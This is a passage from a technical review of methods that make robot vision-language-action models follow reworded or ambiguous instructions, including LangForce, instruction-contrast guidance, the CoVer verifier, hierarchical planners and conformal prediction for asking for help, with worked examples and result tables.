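In simulation, merging only the language model's weights worked about as well as merging all the weights. This is weak evidence that merging would help with reworded instructions, because the language model also processes image features and all of the new conditions in these experiments were visual. Merging might help with synonyms that a robot forgot during fine-tuning. It seems less likely to help where failures occur without forgetting, as in SmolVLA, whose language weights never change during robot training.

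### Making the action depend on the instruction

Wording instructions in more ways won't help a robot that ignores them. Lian and colleagues showed how well robots can do without language, then developed LangForce, a method that changes the training objective to discourage robots from ignoring instructions.

The network processes each demonstration twice. It has 64 learned placeholders, which gather the information that the action module will use. In one pass the placeholders come before the instruction, and because the language model processes its input from left to right, they can reflect only the image. In the other pass they come after the instruction and can reflect both. An extra term in the objective rewards the model for increasing this quantity:

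log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v) = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

As before, v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The left side measures how much more likely the action becomes once the model has the instruction. If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the difference is log 1.8, or about 0.59. If the image alone predicts the action just as well, the difference is zero and the model earns no reward. The right side is the same quantity, written as how much more likely the instruction becomes once the model has the action. LangForce estimates the right side from how well the language model predicts the words of the instruction.

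On four SimplerEnv tasks, the method raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%. The placeholders alone raised it to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the new objective. The exact gain is uncertain because the paper's tables give 66.5% for the full method but its text gives 63.5%. On 24 RoboCasa tasks, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%.

A test with a physical arm is more relevant to language. The researchers recorded demonstrations with four vegetables in the same scene, so the robot needed the instruction to determine which one to pick up. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts, compared with 71 for the same model trained normally. It correctly placed a block in an unseen colour in only 9 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 for the normally trained model and 7 for π0.5.

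The method makes training slightly slower but doesn't slow the robot at run time, when it uses only the second pass. However, the main experiments didn't include reworded instructions, and a robot that pays more attention to its instruction could still misinterpret a new noun. A training objective also can't make up for data in which every scene has only one instruction. Lian and colleagues therefore also recommend recording demonstrations in scenes that allow several tasks.

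### Subtracting what the picture suggests

*Stable Language Guidance* makes a similar comparison while the robot is working. At each step, the model predicts an action with the instruction and again without one. The method then exaggerates the difference between the two scores, using a factor γ greater than 1:

s(a | o, ∅) + γ·[s(a | o, l) − s(a | o, ∅)]

Here o is the observation, l is the instruction and ∅ means no instruction. Suppose someone asks for the blue cup, but a red cup is closer. Without the instruction, reaching for the red cup scores 4 and reaching for the blue cup scores 1. The instruction raises the blue cup's score to 3 but leaves the red cup's at 4, so the robot still reaches for the red cup. With γ = 2, the red cup still scores 4, but the blue cup scores 1 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 5, so the robot reaches for the blue cup. This method requires a second prediction at every step.

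The method also changes training. A language model writes K paraphrases of each instruction, and the loss is the average over all of them:

L = −(1/K) Σ_k log π(a | o, l_k)

Picking one paraphrase at random each time would minimise the same loss on average. Using all K paraphrases gives a steadier signal but needs more computation.

The table shows success rates in percent for five kinds of rewording. The examples are versions of "Put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet."

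| Kind of rewording | Example or key phrase | π0 | π0, paraphrase training | π0, both parts | π0.5 | π0.5, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted words | Move the wine bottle onto the cabinet top | 91.4 | 92.6 | 88.4 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| Added remark | Once you've got a steady hold | 55.8 | 83.6 | 85.4 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| Indirect description | sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks | 7.4 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 30.2 |
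| Added steps | then release it once it is stable | 28.4 | 71.2 | 80.0 | 90.6 | 89.4 |
| Irrelevant condition | Regardless of the drawers being open or closed | 42.4 | 58.6 | 47.0 | 68.6 | 79.0 |
| Average | | 45.1 | 66.8 | 65.5 | 75.6 | 78.7 |

Paraphrase training helped π0 a great deal, but adding the subtraction brought no further gain on average. π0.5 improved by only 3 points with the two combined. Indirect descriptions remained very hard for both models. People also use such descriptions, as when they ask for "something to drink from", though theirs are usually less contrived.

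The same study reports larger gains on damaged instructions. With a blank instruction, for example, the subtraction method raised π0's success rate from 25.2% to 63.4%. The subtraction can't explain this gain, because the two predictions are the same when the instruction is blank and their difference is zero. The gain presumably came from a change in training. Success without an instruction also isn't evidence that the model understands language.

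### Trying several wordings and checking the result

*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoVer, which also acts at run time but leaves the robot's model unchanged. CoVer adds a separate network, called a verifier, that scores how well a proposed movement fits the image and the instruction. Before the robot starts, a vision-language model writes several versions of the instruction. With eight wordings and five proposed movements for each, the verifier scores 40 candidates. CoVer picks the wording with the highest average score, executes the highest-scoring movement for that wording, and then repeats the process from the new position.

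Suppose a user says "turn on the hob" and the robot misunderstands. It may propose movements toward a drawer for that wording, but movements toward the knob for "turn on the stove". A good verifier would score the second group higher, and the robot would turn on the stove.

The verifier needs examples of bad matches, but robot data sets contain mostly successful demonstrations. Kwok and colleagues create bad matches by pairing an image and instruction with a movement from another demonstration. They train the verifier to score these pairings low and the original ones high. The training set also includes 16 machine-written versions of the instructions.

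Given deliberately difficult instructions in SIMPLER, π0 succeeded 41.5% of the time on four familiar tasks. Fine-tuning it on rephrased instructions raised this to 44%, and adding the CoVer verifier to the fine-tuned model raised it to 65.5%. On three tasks with unfamiliar objects and clutter, the fine-tuned model with CoVer succeeded 62.0% of the time, compared with 29.7% for the original π0. Using one random rephrasing without the verifier made little difference, so the improvement depended on the verifier choosing well.

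Checking so many candidates slows the robot down. With π0.5 on a single graphics card, one candidate takes 63 milliseconds and 32 take 873. Writing the alternative wordings in advance avoids a further delay.

Watts and Cui later tested CoVer on twelve SIMPLER tasks, using a π0 model already trained on rephrased instructions, and found no benefit. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Instructions | π0 without CoVer | π0 with CoVer |
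|---|---|---|
| Deliberately convoluted | 24.5 | 21.6 |
| Natural, from a vision-language model | 26.0 | 22.8 |
| Canonical | 36.1 | 26.4 |

Kwok and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the robot achieves the goal at any moment, while Watts and Cui check the final state. But Watts and Cui reached the same conclusion when they switched to Kwok and colleagues' method. They also reproduced CoVer's published baseline by running its code with the verifier off, which makes a faulty setup less likely. The most obvious remaining difference is the choice of tasks, and a verifier may rank movements badly on tasks unlike its training data. The smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance, but Watts and Cui found nothing close to the original gain of about 20 points.

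Rewriting the instruction once with Watts and Cui's rules improved success on the first two sets of instructions, and it adds no delay after the robot starts moving. Developers who can retrain the model can also encode the words separately from the image, as in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding*.

### Turning a request into simple commands

A robot is unlikely to have practised any single command that means "Could you make me a vegetarian sandwich?" Hi Robot, a 2025 system from Shi, Ichter and colleagues, handles such requests by placing a vision-language model above a VLA. The upper model takes the request and the camera images and issues a simple command, such as "pick up the lettuce", which the VLA carries out. According to Kim, Trevithick and colleagues, the Hi Robot team fine-tuned the upper model on labelled demonstrations and synthetic conversations, and the VLA on robot demonstrations.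 Unlike SayCan, such a system doesn't need a fixed list of skills, but its upper model must produce commands the VLA can follow.

Kim, Trevithick and colleagues used a similar arrangement in their kitchen experiments. A version of π0.5 that received the whole request throughout the task succeeded 16.9% of the time, averaged over two training runs. Success rose to 38.1% when the model learned from subtask labels and received one subtask at a time from Fable 5. With labels at three levels and in four styles, success reached 48.5%.

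When the researchers replaced Fable 5's plan with their own and used the simulator to decide when to move on, this last figure rose only to 51.7%. The robot still failed almost half the time with a correct plan and perfect timing, so a better planner would help much less than a better VLA on these tasks.

Performance still depends on how the planner words its commands. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra directed a physical arm in a crossword game with letter cubes. When the researchers banned the names of grid squares, the planner had to use descriptions such as "put the cube to the left of the B cube". An arm trained with subtask labels averaged 2.8 points over five games, and one trained with the richer labels averaged 5.6. Both did better when the planner could name the squares.

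A large planner also makes the robot wait. In one recorded hour of the crossword game, the arm moved for only about nine minutes. Observation and reasoning by the planner took up much of the rest.

### Asking when the words leave the goal open

If a bowl and a wine bottle are both in view, better training can't reveal which one a person means by "put the container on the stove". The robot should ask, but asking about every request would be tiresome, so it needs a rule for deciding when it is too uncertain to act.

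*Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers with a known minimum chance of including the right one. A language model lists several possible next actions and gives each a confidence score. The robot acts if only one option remains in the set, and otherwise asks for help.

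Suppose the set should include the right option at least 80% of the time, and a developer has nine earlier requests with known answers. These form the calibration set. The model's confidence in the right option for each was 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.77, 0.69, 0.58, 0.35 and 0.12. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The developer finds the threshold as follows:

1. Subtract each confidence from 1 to get an error score. The scores run from 0.05 to 0.88.
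2. With n requests and a permitted error rate ε, find the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, counting from the smallest and rounding up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.65.
3. Subtract this score from 1 to get the threshold, 0.35. Keep every option whose confidence is at least that high.

The table applies the threshold to two new requests.

| Option | "Put the bowl on the stove" | "Put the container on the stove" |
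|---|---|---|
| Move the bowl | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Move the wine bottle | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Move the cream cheese | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| None of these | 0.02 | 0.05 |

For the first request, only the bowl passes, so the robot moves it. For the second, both the bowl and the wine bottle pass, so the robot asks which one the person wants.

The 80% figure comes from ranking ten requests, the new one and nine earlier ones, by the model's confidence in the right option for each. If the new request is the same kind as the earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places. The set misses the right option only if the new request is in one of the two lowest places, a probability of 2 in 10. This holds even if the model is generally overconfident. A poor model leaves more options in the set, so the robot asks more often.

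Misses accumulate over a long plan, just as execution errors do, so a threshold set for single steps isn't enough. KnowNo instead calibrates on whole plans, using the lowest confidence the model assigns to any correct step in each plan.

The guarantee weakens when new instructions differ from the calibration set, because the ranking argument no longer applies. Suppose the nine earlier requests came from engineers who always said "stove" and "bowl", but the robot's owner says "hob" and "dish". If the model's confidence in the right option falls below 0.35 for 40% of the owner's requests, the set includes the right option only 60% of the time. The robot may not ask, because a wrong option could be the only one that passes the threshold.

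Even without such a change, the guarantee holds only on average over all requests. If one request in ten is a hint, a robot could keep the right option for 88% of the other requests and only 8% of the hints, and still reach 80% overall. A developer who wants the guarantee to hold for particular users or a particular kind of request needs calibration examples from those users or of that kind.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) applies the same idea to translating instructions into linear temporal logic. A language model answers a series of questions to build the formula piece by piece, and conformal prediction determines whether it is certain enough to continue or should ask for help. The developer chooses what share of the finished formulas should be correct. This guarantee also depends on new commands resembling the calibration examples.

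Asking a person for help works only if they can understand the question. Few people could choose between the formulas F b and ¬b U s, so a household robot would have to put the choice in ordinary language. Most people could say whether the stove should be on before the bowl goes on it. A VLA on its own has no list of goals or formulas to compare, so it would need a planner above it, as in Hi Robot, to use either method.
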